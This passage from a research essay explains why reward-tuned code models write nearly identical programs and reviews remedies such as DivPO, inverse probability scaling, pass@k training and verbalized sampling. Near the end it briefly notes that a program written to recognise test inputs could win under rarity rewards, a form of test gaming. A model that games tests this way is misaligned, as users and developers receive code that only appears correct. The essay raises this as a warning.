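At a temperature of 0.2, the same method fails. The sampler raises the model's 92-to-1 odds to the fifth power, so the one-pass solution would appear about once in seven billion draws. If someone could measure those odds and mistook them for the model's own, they would calculate a change in log-odds of about 22.1 and a reward gap of 2.2, which would suggest that raters chose the sort 90% of the time.

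Multiplying the sharpened log-odds by 0.2 returns the original 4.52, but only because a single token decides the approach in this example. The correction assumes that temperature sharpens the distribution over whole answers, which isn't true for real programs.

Even at T = 1, inferring the vote from a change in log-odds requires knowing beta, which developers often don't publish. For the same change, a guess of 0.05 implies a 55–45 vote, 0.2 implies 69–31, and 1 implies 98–2. The inference also assumes that training reached its optimum. A run that covered half the distance in log-odds would give 55–45, and the runs by Kirk and colleagues, in which a larger beta reduced variety, suggest that real training can miss the optimum in less simple ways. Finally, the comparison has to start from the SFT model. Someone who used the base model instead would attribute all of the changes from SFT to the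 reward.

The formula also returns a number when there was no preference. The next table shows the estimates it would give for the share of raters who prefer the sort to each rival, assuming a beta of 0.1.

| What happened in training | One pass | Heap | Remove the maximum | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters preferred the sort 60–40 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Typicality bias, alpha 0.2 | 52% | 55% | 56% | 58% |
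| Test reward only, pass rate raised from 50% to 99% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 63% |

The bottom row comes from the idealised drift calculation, in which all passing programs earn the same reward. It looks nearly the same as a real 60–40 preference, and sampling error could easily hide the difference. Typicality bias is easier to recognise because the apparent preference grows as the rival gets rarer. So the reading is only useful if you already know that the training used preferences and not just tests.

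Researchers who have the weights can compare individual texts without sampling. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) treated Zephyr, a DPO-trained model, as a reward model. They scored each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model. They left out beta, which doesn't affect which of two answers scores higher. For each formatting feature, they used 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that feature. The answer with exclamation marks scored higher in 72% of pairs, and the answer with bold text scored higher in 37.5%.

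The same method would work for two programs, but it would measure only the gap between those two texts. Measuring the gap between two algorithms requires summing the probabilities of all the texts that implement each one.

### What reward models score when quality is equal

The most direct way to find out what a reward favours is to score programs with it. For the second-largest-number task, one could write several passing versions of each of the five approaches, match them for length and comments, and check whether scores differ more between approaches than within them. Nobody seems to have published such a test for code.

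The closest available test is the benchmark in *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), which has about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. One program in each pair is better for its correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. Of the dozens of existing reward models tested, most had limited ability to judge anything except correctness. Reward-model error is therefore a plausible explanation for the convergence whenever developers use such a model to choose between working programs. But because every pair has a better program, we can't tell from a high score whether a reward model stays neutral when neither program is better.

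Paul and colleagues also observe that post-training for code mostly avoids reward models and relies on running the programs. If developers trained a model this way, there may be no learned preference between algorithms to recover. Preferences can still enter training in other ways, though, such as through the judges that ranked answers for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

An automatic reward can also favor one correct program over another. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five kinds of reward. Three check whether the software can extract the code, whether it parses, and whether a static checker (a program that inspects code without running it) finds problems, including problems of style and complexity. A fourth runs the tests. The fifth rewards similarity to a reference solution, in both its tokens and its syntax tree. If the reference solution sorts, a correct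 one-pass program scores lower under that fifth reward, even if nobody involved prefers sorting. If the difference is only 0.1 and beta is 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the sort by 2.7.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) carried out the kind of audit for ordinary text that is missing for code. It tested five reward models on school maths questions. Each question had one wrong answer and a short and a long version of the correct answer, averaging 171 and 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often in either version. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long, but several newer ones chose it less often, and sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer above it. The newer models' developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length, and seem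 to have overcorrected.

The two errors would have opposite effects on the twenty sorts. A reward model that favours length would push a code model towards a commented ten-line loop, while one that penalises length would push it towards the one-line sort. Knowing only that reward models have a "length bias" therefore doesn't help explain the sorts, and could mislead.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether rewards depended on the style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable an answer was under one model than under a panel of others, then correlated that with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations. If the same holds for code, a reward model could favour programs written in the style of a model that supplied much of its training data, regardless of the algorithm.

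Some of these preferences come from people, and others arise in the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting or jargon, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Across those pairs, feature strength correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's choices. The reward models agreed with the human majority about 85% of the time on list formatting, but disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

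One likely source was a small imbalance in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the one with jargon was preferred 54.4% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of only 0.18, but a beta of 0.1 would turn it into a factor of almost 6. Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, count which answer scores higher and ignore by how much. A reward model almost never gives two texts exactly equal scores, so even a negligible difference counts as a preference. To predict how far a preference would narrow a tuned model's output, we would need the size of the gap and the beta.

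A small amount of biased data can teach a reward model to prefer a format. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues first trained a reward model on preference data from which they had removed every answer with a list. On pairs that were identical apart from the list, it chose the version with the list 51% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured lists, which made up 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring bold text raised the figure for bold from 57.5% to 88%. They then ran DPO on answers ranked by these reward models, and the resulting language models used more lists and bold text than the model they started from. Reward models could plausibly come to favour docstrings and type hints in code in the same way. That would make programs look more alike even if the reward model had no preference between algorithms.

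### A reward for one answer can't value a set

A perfect reward model would still have no way to ask for variety. It takes a request and one answer and returns one number, so nothing in its input tells it what the other nineteen answers were. The model's average reward is

average reward = sum over programs of tuned(y) × r(y)

Replacing a heapsort with another sort changes this sum by the difference between their scores, whether the set contained one heapsort or ten.

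On the list [5, 5], the one-line sort crashes, but a one-pass version might return an empty value. Suppose the request doesn't specify which to do, and 60% of users want an error and 40% want an empty value. A fair rater would score the sort at 0.6 and the one-pass version at 0.4. A user who draws two programs gets a suitable one 60% of the time if both are sorts, and every time if there is one of each. But the average reward is 0.6 for the two sorts and 0.5 for the mixed pair, so the more useful pair gets the lower average reward.

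Comparing two answers doesn't let raters reward variety, because they only judge which answer is better, and the Bradley-Terry fit converts their votes into a separate score for each one. The KL penalty depends on the whole distribution, but it can only preserve variety that the reference model already had. Twenty nearly identical sorting programs are therefore poor evidence that developers or raters disliked variety. In the usual setup, nobody could express a preference for it, which is why some researchers have tried changing the reward to depend on groups of answers.

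### Why agreement says little about correctness

Twenty matching programs would be good evidence that the program is right if the model were calibrated, in the sense that the answers it gives 60% of the time are right 60% of the time.

Both kinds of reward training can break this link. Suppose that, for the ambiguous request, 60% of users want the program to raise an error, and a base model raises one in 60% of its programs. If training rewards a program for matching the user's wishes, a model that keeps this 60–40 mixture earns the reward 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always raises an error earns it 60% of the time. Training therefore favours the second model, which is more accurate but worse calibrated, since its answers agree completely and are still wrong for 40% of users.

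Typicality bias and a low temperature have a similar effect, but without the benefit of training on the right answer. With the numbers used earlier, the two together raise the base model's odds to the fifteenth power. This turns a 60–40 split into 99.8% agreement, even though the model has learned nothing more about what users want.

Reward models also tend to penalise answers that admit doubt. Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. All five reward models favoured a plain wrong answer over the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the correct answer carried the hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues also attached labels of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, and measured how well the label each reward model scored highest correlated with whether that model could pick out the correct answer.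 The correlations ranged from zero to 0.35. These experiments tested reward models, not the language models trained on them, so they show a pressure towards confident answers but not how much it has affected any tuned model.

A second weakness of agreement between separately drawn programs is that they may fail on the same inputs. Engineers studied this problem in N-version programming, where several programmers implement one specification and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If three versions each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, the majority fails on about 0.03%. If they all fail on the same inputs, the majority still fails on 1%. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

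In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated that experiment with AI agents, which can run and correct their own code. They asked 23 models to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the original entry test of 200 cases. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

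Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Each program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions used the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form an obtuse triangle. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, often across different languages and developers.

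Voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387, and voting easily removes its effect. Almost all the remaining failures come from the shared mistake. The figures closely fit a pool in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, so that any trio containing at least two of them fails there too. Ron and colleagues drew only one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so their result doesn't show how often one model repeats its own errors.

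Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured that directly. They drew five programs for every combination of 12 models, five languages and three prompts, on 224 contest problems of medium difficulty and at a temperature of 0.6. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, they compared which of the remaining tests each pair failed. If two programs fail F and G of N tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is

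expected overlap = F × G / N

If two programs each fail 4 of 20 tests and their failures are independent, they will share 0.8 failures on average, so sharing all four is strong evidence of a common cause. About 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance predicts on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on edge cases. But the chance baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the excess may come from a few difficult tests that programs fail for unrelated reasons.

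In the same study, a majority vote over five programs from a mixture of models delivered 44% of the benefit expected from independent failures. Five programs from the same model delivered 24%, slightly less than the 27% from three, so extra votes from one model soon stop adding information. Even the most reliable pair of models reached only 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the better of the two alone.

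Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the partly correct programs and found that those using the same algorithm often shared its faults. On one problem, many programs looped K times where a direct calculation would do, and all of them ran out of time on the same large inputs. Programs that failed in different ways could also share a fault, so varied outputs don't guarantee independent reasoning. On another problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most made the same error of relying on a grid's dimensions when the arrangement of its cells mattered.

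More favourable evidence comes from *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), which compared programs by 14 models with thousands of older human solutions to three contest problems. A pair of programs counted as failing only if both failed. If programs that each fail on one input in 10,000 failed independently, a pair would be 10,000 times more reliable than a single program. On the simplest problem, pairs of model-written programs were about 3,340 times more reliable, and pairs of human programs only 168 times. The model-written programs therefore failed more independently than the human ones, though not fully independently.

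That doesn't show that one model's samples are more independent than feared, because each pair came from a pool of many models and four programming languages. The advantage also wasn't consistent, since human pairs did better among the most reliable programs on a problem about factorials. More than 90% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs for that problem were only partly correct. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models misread the required output format, and twenty matching programs with that mistake would all have been wrong.

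Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 made the model-written pairs more complementary on two of the three problems, where pairs at 1.5 were 3.5 and 4.7 times as reliable as single programs. On the factorial problem, pairs stayed about 1.15 times as reliable, because a higher temperature didn't correct the common error. The higher temperature also reduced the number of usable programs on one problem from 3,723 to 1,964. Pairing a model's program with a human one generally worked better than pairing two from the same source, and temperature made no difference for these mixed pairs.

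## Does changing the reward or the prompt bring the variety back?

Developers can test whether the reward reduces variety, which samples alone can't show, by training two copies of one model on the same problems and changing only the reward. If one copy then writes only sorts for the second-largest-number task while the other still writes all five approaches, and both pass equally often, the change in reward caused the difference. If a tuned model writes a heap solution when the prompt asks for an unusual one, it can still write heaps, however rarely it does so unasked.

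Neither result shows what caused the original narrowing, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. A bonus for variety could offset narrowing that SFT produced, and more SFT can restore variety without changing the reward. Skobelev and colleagues showed the latter on code by fine-tuning four small instruction-tuned models on human solutions from CodeNet, a large collection of programs for coding tasks. They divided the average similarity of two model programs by that of two human programs. This ratio started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models were already more varied than people, and fine-tuning moved it towards 1 from both sides. The comparison includes all programs that parse, even incorrect ones, so it doesn't show how much of the change was among correct programs.

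### Preferring the rare good answer

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) leaves the DPO formula alone and changes which answers it compares. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, build each pair as follows:

1. Draw many answers to one prompt from the model.
2. Score every answer with a reward model.
3. Put the answers that score near the top of the range in one pool and those near the bottom in another. A threshold, rho, sets the width of each pool as a percentage of the range.
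4. Take the rarest answer in the top pool as the preferred one and the commonest answer in the bottom pool as the rejected one.

With rho at zero, this is ordinary DPO on the best and worst answers. A larger rho admits answers that score a little lower but differ more from the rest. Rarity can be measured by low probability under the model, uncommon words, or a judging model's assessment.

The reward in one of their experiments resembles a reward for passing tests. The prompt asks for an invented person's first name, city and job in a fixed format, and any answer in that format earns 1. Since all valid answers tie, both pools contain all of them, and a rare valid answer beats a common valid one. Extra pairs of valid and invalid answers keep the model's answers in the format. In the second-largest-number task, a program that passes the tests using a heap would likewise beat one that passes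 using a sort.

Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and drew 10,000 answers from each version. The number of distinct values per valid answer, averaged over the three fields, was 24% at the start, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO, with both methods trained on freshly sampled answers. These percentages exaggerate the fall under DPO, because the starting model got the format right only 46% of the time and the trained models nearly always did. In absolute numbers, the starting model produced about 1,100 distinct values per field, DPO about 850 and DivPO about 5,400. DivPO therefore made the model far more varied than it had been at the start, with no loss of valid answers.

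On story tasks, DivPO increased variety but lowered quality. When the models listed five keywords for a story title, DivPO with rho at 30% gave 74.6% more variety than DPO and a 6.4% lower quality score. The gain in variety was smaller when Llama wrote full stories from those keywords. The DivPO stories contained 15% more distinct words than the DPO stories and scored about 2% lower on quality.

The keyword runs used the same starting model and the same scored answers for DPO and DivPO, so the choice of pairs explains the difference in their results. None of these experiments used code, where rarity would be harder to define. A sorting function with eccentric comments has a low probability as text, so the simplest version of DivPO could reward the comments and leave the algorithm unchanged.

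### Dividing the reward by the answer's frequency

Inverse probability scaling acts directly on the drift that lets a common program pull ahead of an equally good rare one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offset the head start of common answers by replacing the reward r(y) with

r(y) / share(y)

where share(y) is the current probability of that kind of answer. Training treats the share as a fixed number when it computes the update.

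Suppose the base model passes half the time, so that the sort and recursion make up 0.20 and 0.04 of everything it writes. Each program's score changes at a rate equal to its share times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With the ordinary reward, the average is 0.5. When the reward is divided by share, each of the five passing approaches contributes share × 1/share, or 1, so the average is 5.

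| | Sort | Recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all output | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary reward | 1 | 1 |
| Rate of change of its score | 0.20 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10 | 0.04 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.02 |
| Reward after division | 5 | 25 |
| Rate of change of its score | 0.20 × (5 − 5) = 0 | 0.04 × (25 − 5) = 0.80 |

Under the ordinary reward, the log-odds of the sort over recursion rise at a rate of 0.08. After the division they fall at 0.80, and they keep falling until the two shares are equal. Sinha and colleagues prove that in this idealised setting each answer's final share is proportional to its reward, so the five approaches would each end with a share of 0.20 and the failing programs with zero.

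That result goes beyond restoring the base model, which wrote the sort five times as often as recursion. It also makes partial credit risky. If a program that passes half the tests earned 0.5, each kind of program that did so would end up half as common as each correct kind. The benefit of partial credit is uncertain elsewhere too, since *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found no consistent gain in pass@k from rewarding the share of tests passed instead of a full pass.

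A real run has to estimate the shares from each group of samples. If a group of 16 contains four passing sorts and one passing recursion, their shares are 4/16 and 1/16, so each sort gets a reward of 4 and the recursion gets 16. The four sorts together get the same total reward as the single recursion. A lower limit on the share prevents extreme rewards. With a limit of 0.1, the recursion would get 10.

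The method depends on what counts as the same answer. If it means identical text, the 16 programs probably all differ, so every passing program gets the same multiplier and nothing changes. Nothing changes if it means identical output on the tests either, because all passing programs then count as one kind. The method therefore needs a checker that can recognise algorithms, as the replay method of d'Aliberti and colleagues does. It also can't restore variety to a model that already writes only sorts, because 16 passing sorts get equal rewards and GRPO has no differences to learn from.

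Sinha and colleagues tested the method with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on puzzles with a known list of valid answers. They measured the share of those answers that appeared in repeated sampling.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional block structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical expressions | 10% | 61% |

Only the reward calculation differed between the two columns, so this is good evidence that the calculation contributed to the narrowing. But the measure doesn't count invalid answers, so it can't show whether correctness stayed equal. The logical expressions are the closest to code, but with two variables and three operators, they are much simpler than a contest program. The benefit also varied with group size, and in groups of four the graph result was only 18%.

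In a smaller experiment, two destinations on a grid earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and seven to the other. GRPO eventually chose the destination with 35 paths nearly every time. With scaled rewards, the model kept visiting both but used only a few of the paths to each. For code, that would mean using several algorithms but writing each one in much the same way, which is the kind of variety most people who want variety are looking for.

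Sinha and colleagues also argue that collapse is inevitable under the ordinary reward, even with a KL penalty. This claim is too strong, because a large penalty preserved variety on one of the puzzles d'Aliberti and colleagues used.

### Rewarding differences between numbered roles

Mode-conditioned reinforcement learning makes variety something a user can switch on. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), the system prompt tells the model that it is role 1, role 2 and so on up to role 6, with no description of any role. Each role answers the same request, and training then works like this:

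1. A reward model scores the six answers.
2. Each score faces a threshold for that particular prompt, based on five answers from the model before training.
3. An answer above the threshold earns a bonus equal to its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. An answer below it earns no bonus, however unusual it is.
4. Penalties discourage excessive length, switching language and mentioning the role.
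5. GRPO updates the one model that plays all six roles.

If the variety bonus is based on each answer's distance to the nearest other answer, five identical answers can't earn it merely because a sixth is very different. When the prompt doesn't assign a role, the model gives a single ordinary answer.

The experiments cover scientific ideas and creative writing. With written reasoning turned off, the average distance between answers from Qwen3-8B rose from 0.164 to 0.419, compared with 0.271 for a version trained with DivPO. Versions trained with parts of the reward missing are the most useful for finding a cause. Training on quality alone left the answers less varied than giving the untrained model the numbered roles, so the variety came from the distance bonus. Training on the bonus alone produced the most varied answers, but without the threshold to keep them usable, accuracy collapsed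 when the model used its roles.

The effect on correctness is less clear than it looks from the headline figures. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but the model took those tests without the roles it used in the variety tests. More than four fifths of the gain came from two benchmarks, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, and accuracy on school maths problems rose only from 84.5% to 86.7%. With roles and written reasoning turned on, the distance on one writing benchmark rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

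In one example, when asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles produced six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These answers are more varied, but they seem to fit the request less well.

For code, a test suite could replace the quality threshold. The bonus would need a better measure of variety than a general embedding, which may barely change when the algorithm does.

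### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Training on pass@k rewards a group of programs when at least one of them passes. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this as maximising the best reward in a set instead of the average, and credits it with preserving variety. The mathematics suggests a more limited benefit. If a model passes a problem with probability P, the objective and its slope are

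pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

slope = k × (1 − P)^(k−1)

At k = 8, the slope of pass@k with respect to the model's solve rate is about 6.9 for a problem the model solves 2% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. In ordinary training, the slope is 1 for both. Pass@8 training therefore gives the most weight to problems the model rarely solves, which should help the model keep its ability to solve them.

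Within a single problem, however, the objective depends only on the pass rate P, so two passing programs that both sort score exactly as much as one that sorts and one that uses a heap. The objective's slope changes how fast the model learns but not in which direction. In the idealised drift calculation, the mixture of passing programs at any given pass rate is therefore the same as under ordinary training. Pass@8 training keeps more variety because it can stop at a lower pass rate. A model that passes half the time succeeds within eight attempts 99.6% of the time, so further training would gain little. If training stops there, the model still uses all five approaches in their original proportions, but it fails half the time, which is a poor result for someone who draws one program.

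*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested such an objective on code, using a benchmark with about 13,000 training problems from programming contests. Pass@8 got worse as ordinary training went on, and training on pass@k gave the best pass@8. The model trained on pass@k also stayed closer to its reference model, which the study attributes to the objective rarely giving a learning signal. That fits the explanation above, but pass@8 doesn't count distinct algorithms, so it can't show whether the correct programs became more varied.

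Le Bronnec and colleagues come closer to answering that question for code. In their runs, the plain test reward usually made programs more alike, while two altered versions of it usually made them less alike. So changing the reward can reverse the usual effect on real programming problems, although these comparisons also include programs that fail.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

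Changing the prompt needs no training. In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five responses in one reply, each with a stated probability, and tell it to sample them at random from the full distribution. In another version, they ask only for responses with a probability below 0.10, to get unusual ones.

Their explanation is that a narrow model gives the most typical answer to any prompt. That answer may be a sort when the prompt requests one program, but it is a list of different programs when the prompt requests five. A single reply can therefore contain a sort, a heap and a recursion even at a temperature of zero. Four such replies might repeat the same five programs, so twenty programs obtained this way may contain only five ideas.

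Zhang and colleagues' prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as a direct request, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. Larger models gained more. They report no loss of factual accuracy, but quality fell when they asked for too many responses at once. These results concern poems, stories and jokes.

The stated probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers at once, on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the possibilities when it stated probabilities and 92.4% when it didn't, while GPT-4o covered 87.2% with them and 92.8% without. Most of the variety seems to come from asking for several answers together. A model that states a distribution may also be unable to follow it when it gives one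 answer at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes this claim in its title, and one of the prompts it tried told a model how often it had given each answer. Someone who wants a program drawn according to the stated probabilities should do the random draw in ordinary software.

A related method chooses the approach separately from writing the program. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes it as a baseline for open-ended text, in which one call samples a short plan at a temperature of 1.2 and a second carries it out at the default temperature. This would suit code because the high temperature would affect only the choice of approach, such as a sort or a heap, and syntax errors would be no more likely than usual.

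Better prompts evidently can't fully restore the variety that tuning removes from stories and answers to open-ended questions. Springer and colleagues tried both planning first and asking for several stories in one context, and the tuned models still wrote less varied stories than their base models. Changing the training worked better, closing about 85% of the gap on stories in a 2.5-billion-parameter model. Their models learned during pretraining to write a short description of a text's content before the text itself. SFT then taught the models to write good responses from such descriptions without changing how they chose the descriptions. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) put some layers of the pretrained model back into its tuned version. The restored models gave more varied answers to open-ended questions than the tuned ones, even when both received the verbalized sampling prompt.

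The best-supported way to bring variety back in code is to show the model its earlier programs and ask for a fundamentally different algorithm. In Jangra and Muresan's tests, this made Gemma 4 31B's programs much more varied with little loss of correctness. The model could therefore still produce the alternatives, although it may have assigned them very little probability under the original request.

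### When the same program is the better result

Many requests have one best answer, so varying the answer gives some users a worse one. A recursive solution to the second-largest-number task that removes one item per call would crash in Python on a list of a few thousand numbers, because Python limits the depth of nested calls to about 1,000 by default. It could still pass a test suite of short lists, and inverse probability scaling would then give it 25 times the reward because it is rare.

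The same problem is more serious when the tests miss a security flaw. A database query that inserts a user's text directly into the command may return the right rows in every test and still let an attacker run their own commands. If a model has learned to always pass the text separately, nobody should restore the variety it lost. A program written to recognise the test inputs is another rare way to pass, and any reward for rarity would favour it unless something else detects the cheating. Sinha and colleagues warn that preserving variety can preserve undesirable answers if the reward doesn't penalise them enough.

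Similar solutions to similar tasks also make a codebase easier to maintain. Five ways of finding the second-largest number would slow down a team that reads and repairs hundreds of functions. A model that writes the most dependable program by default and offers alternatives on request would suit such a team and still serve someone who wants twenty different attempts. The numbered roles and the prompting methods allow this, but inverse probability scaling doesn't, because it changes the answer to every ordinary request.
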